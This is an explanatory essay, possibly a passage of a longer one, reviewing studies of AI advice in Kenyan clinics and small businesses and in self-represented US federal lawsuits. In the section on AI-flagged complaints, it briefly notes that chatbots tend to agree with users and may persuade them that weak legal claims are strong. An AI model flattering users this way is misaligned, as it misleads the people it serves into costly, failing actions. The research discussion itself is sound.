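A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel again judged that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The AI cost about four cents per patient.

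The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not cleared up. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't show whether patients benefited.

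Treatment failure is so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, one of the researchers told Michigan Public. That is 14 times as many as this trial had. If the tool does help, Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that it prevents about five failures per 1,000 patients.

Clinicians in the trial also often failed to act fully on the tool's good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. At most 82 of those could have involved neutral or bad advice, so most were failures to act fully on good advice. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it may partly explain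 the weak result, since the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

These clinics may not be typical, because Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback. The tool might do more good in a clinic without such checks, but that clinic might also lack the staff to coach people in using it.

### Advice for small businesses

AI Consult comments on a decision a trained clinician has already made. But most people who ask a chatbot for advice want it to tell them what to do, and they must judge the answer themselves. An experiment with small businesses in Kenya tested whether such advice is better than none.

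Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of businesses ranging from fast-food outlets to poultry farms. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Half the owners received free access to a WhatsApp assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a guide to running a small business, the kind of help that owners in poorer countries can usually get. Only one of the 640 mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business, so the study comes close to comparing the assistant with no help.

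On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But the final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%.

Stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the two groups differed in which ones they chose. Weaker performers were especially likely to act on generic advice to lower prices and spend money on advertising. Stronger performers chose changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

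Generic advice that sounds sensible, such as "lower your prices to attract customers", could do harm. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day at 50 shillings each, and each item costs the shop 40. It makes a profit of 1,000 shillings a day. If the owner cuts the price by 10%, to 45 shillings, the profit on each item halves, and the shop has to sell 200 items a day to make as much as before. Only someone who knows the shop's margins and customers can tell that the advice is wrong there.

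*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to a lack of judgement. That fits the claim that people less able to oversee AI catch fewer of its errors, but the experiment did not measure judgement directly. Past revenue and profits also reflect location, luck and savings, and an owner with no savings may be unable to afford the better suggestions. The owners reported their own results, for only two months, and the analysis of which advice they followed was exploratory. Newer models may also give less generic advice than GPT-4 did.

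AI may also encourage people to start businesses they otherwise would not have. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which draws on registrations of 12.8 million new Chinese firms, found that more firms started after ChatGPT's release and that small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the entire increase. The increase was concentrated in areas with more AI skills. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) also found that AI brought in more solo founders without a proportional rise in high-quality ventures.

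### More people suing without a lawyer

Something similar has happened in American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490.

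The rise came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in areas where people had often sued without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and employment discrimination, with little change in patents and other specialised fields. We would expect this if AI makes it easier to write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, but helps less with the expert work that follows.

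Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged AI-written text in 1% of the 2023 complaints and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and has disproportionately few from self-represented litigants, so it doesn't show how many of these litigants use AI.

None of this proves that AI caused the rise. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so there are no courts without it to use as a comparison, and Shah and Levy say they don't identify a causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) offers other explanations, including growing household debt and a retreat by federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. It also argues that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on kinds of text they weren't tested on.

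Debt is probably not the main cause of the rise in self-represented filings in federal court. People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, but the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell. Self-represented filings did increase around the 2008 recession, by 42% between 2008 and 2012 according to Georgetown Law, or by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013 according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Both figures are well below the recent rise, which took filings to 79% above their long-run average.

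Weaker federal enforcement could explain some of the increase in 2025, but the number of self-represented cases was already rising in 2023 and 2024. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints written before 2023, so false alarms can't account for much of the 18%.

AI therefore probably caused much of the rise, but exactly how much is unknown. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet shown whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

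### What unchanged outcomes mean

The larger number of self-represented cases ended in much the same way as before. The table covers cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Share before AI | Share since AI | Cases per quarter before AI | Cases per quarter by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 20% | 23% | about 390 | over 900 |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% | about 1,200 | over 2,500 |

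Outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

The share of cases that settled rose slightly, when it should have fallen if AI had mainly drawn in hopeless cases. Because there were so many more cases, over 500 more people a quarter reached a settlement. If they would otherwise have had no lawyer and no lawsuit, AI may have done them a lot of good. There were also about 1,300 more dismissals a quarter, or roughly five for every two extra settlements.

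A stable average can hide opposite effects. Suppose 2,000 people sued each quarter before AI and 20% of them settled, while 4,000 sue now and 23% settle. If AI made no difference to the original 2,000, the newcomers must be settling 26% of the time, which would mean AI brought in slightly stronger claims. If AI raised the original group's rate to 30%, the newcomers' rate is only 16%, which would mean AI helped people who would have sued anyway and brought in weaker claims. The court data are consistent with both explanations.

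Settlements are also hard to interpret. A company may pay $5,000 to end a baseless lawsuit because fighting it would cost $10,000. Without knowing how much people received or how good their claims were, we can't treat every settlement as a just outcome.

### Complaints that look AI-written

To measure AI's effect more directly, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented complaints with and without signs of AI writing. The signs, combined into one measure, were more even sentence lengths, a more varied vocabulary and words that AI uses unusually often. Compared with the years before ChatGPT, an additional 13.9% of complaints not written on standard court forms showed strong signs of AI.

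These AI-flagged complaints contained 37% more legal citations for their length than the other recent ones. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The AI-flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had formally answered. Among cases that reached a judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the AI-flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

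Cohen-Sasson describes this as greater access to drafting without a matching gain in access to legal remedies. One possible reason is that the work of writing a complaint used to discourage people with weak cases. Another is that chatbots tend to agree with their users and may convince them that a weak claim is strong. Colbert, who worked at a firm that defends such cases, also noticed more filings that looked professional but were legally unsound (*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, 2026).

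The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI harmed these cases, because people with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI. The measure also flags some people for their natural writing style, and it would miss people who used AI for research but wrote the complaint themselves.

Even a perfect measure of AI use would not show whether AI is better than nothing, because Cohen-Sasson compares people who sued with visible AI help with other people who sued. Testing that would require comparing the AI-assisted group with people who had a similar grievance and never sued. Someone whose case a judge dismisses may have lost a $405 filing fee and many hours of work, but they had a chance of a remedy.

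The new litigants are not mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But the total grew so much that the number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, if these rates apply to Cohen-Sasson's average quarterly counts of plaintiffs.

Some people who use AI to sue without a lawyer are able to check its work. Law360 Pulse describes a software engineering manager at Google who contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities with AI's help. His alternative to AI was no lawyer, and he has since partly defeated an attempt to dismiss one of the suits. In another case, a woman filed five or six long complaints, apparently with AI's help, and the court threw the case out. A defence lawyer said her claim was good enough that a lawyer would have won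 her something. If a lawyer would have taken the case, AI was worse than the help she could have had.

### Who pays for the extra filings

Even if AI leaves litigants better off, it makes more work for other people. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry records a step in a case, such as a motion or an order, that takes some of the court's time. There were nearly twice as many of these cases, and they produced 38% more entries each, on average.

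Federal courts can't easily add judges to handle the growing number of AI-assisted filings, because Congress fixes the number of judgeships. In one case reported by The Decoder, a plaintiff used AI to write a new complaint and added 50 other filings. The court had to read and catalogue all of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case. Schiltz has called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts."

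Lawsuits filed with AI's help also cost the people being sued money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that a law firm that represents employers counted 49% more self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025. If someone pays $405 to the court and $20 for a chatbot to file a baseless suit, and the employer spends $10,000 to have it dismissed, the employer spends more than 20 times as much. Better AI may not solve this problem, because a more convincing complaint can take longer to answer even if the claim behind it is no stronger.

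But a cost to the defendant isn't always a harm. An employer that underpaid a worker has to hire a lawyer when the worker sues, and AI may be the only reason the employer has to answer the claim. Shah and Levy also found that cases in which both sides have lawyers produce 23% more entries than before. Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden when companies can use AI to file debt claims in bulk.

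So far, the extra work has not visibly slowed the courts. Self-represented cases take about as long as they did before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be absorbing the work by spending less time on each filing, which the data would not show. Arbel (2025) argues that courts could preserve the gains in access despite rising caseloads if they carefully adopt AI themselves.

### What separates the gains from the losses

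Doing nothing was already risky in the clinics, where patients needed treatment that day and clinicians working without AI made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits. The business owners could have kept their prices as they were, so bad advice did them more damage by replacing a decision that was working reasonably well.

It also matters who receives the advice and how easily they can test it. The clinical officer who spoke to Michigan Public was treating a baby for what seemed to be a cold when an alert from AI Consult prompted her to check his heart. She listened, heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If the alert had been wrong, she would have lost a minute. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may need weeks to learn whether that was a mistake, and a litigant may learn that a complaint is faulty only when the judge dismisses it.

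Penda built its tool for the clinics and adjusted it when it raised too many alerts. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits, so the later version ran automatically. Otis and colleagues also spent four months building an assistant for Kenyan businesses, but struggling owners still lost money. A tool made for the task can give more relevant advice without making its users better at choosing among its suggestions.

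The owners' losses also count against the idea that people check AI carefully when its errors hurt them. These owners followed bad advice even though the lost profits were their own. Making litigants pay more for baseless filings might discourage some of them, but it would not help them recognise a baseless claim. In the clinics, errors mostly harm the patient, so the protection came from a trained clinician and an employer that tracked whether staff acted on the alerts.

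The three settings differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most. Researchers could try to find out by giving the same AI tool to clinicians and directly to patients.

The case for unchecked AI may be strongest for people being sued, since they can lose by default if they do nothing. They did not drive the surge in federal court, where cases with only the defendant unrepresented fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. But state and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation, and Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there, though they have not yet measured it.
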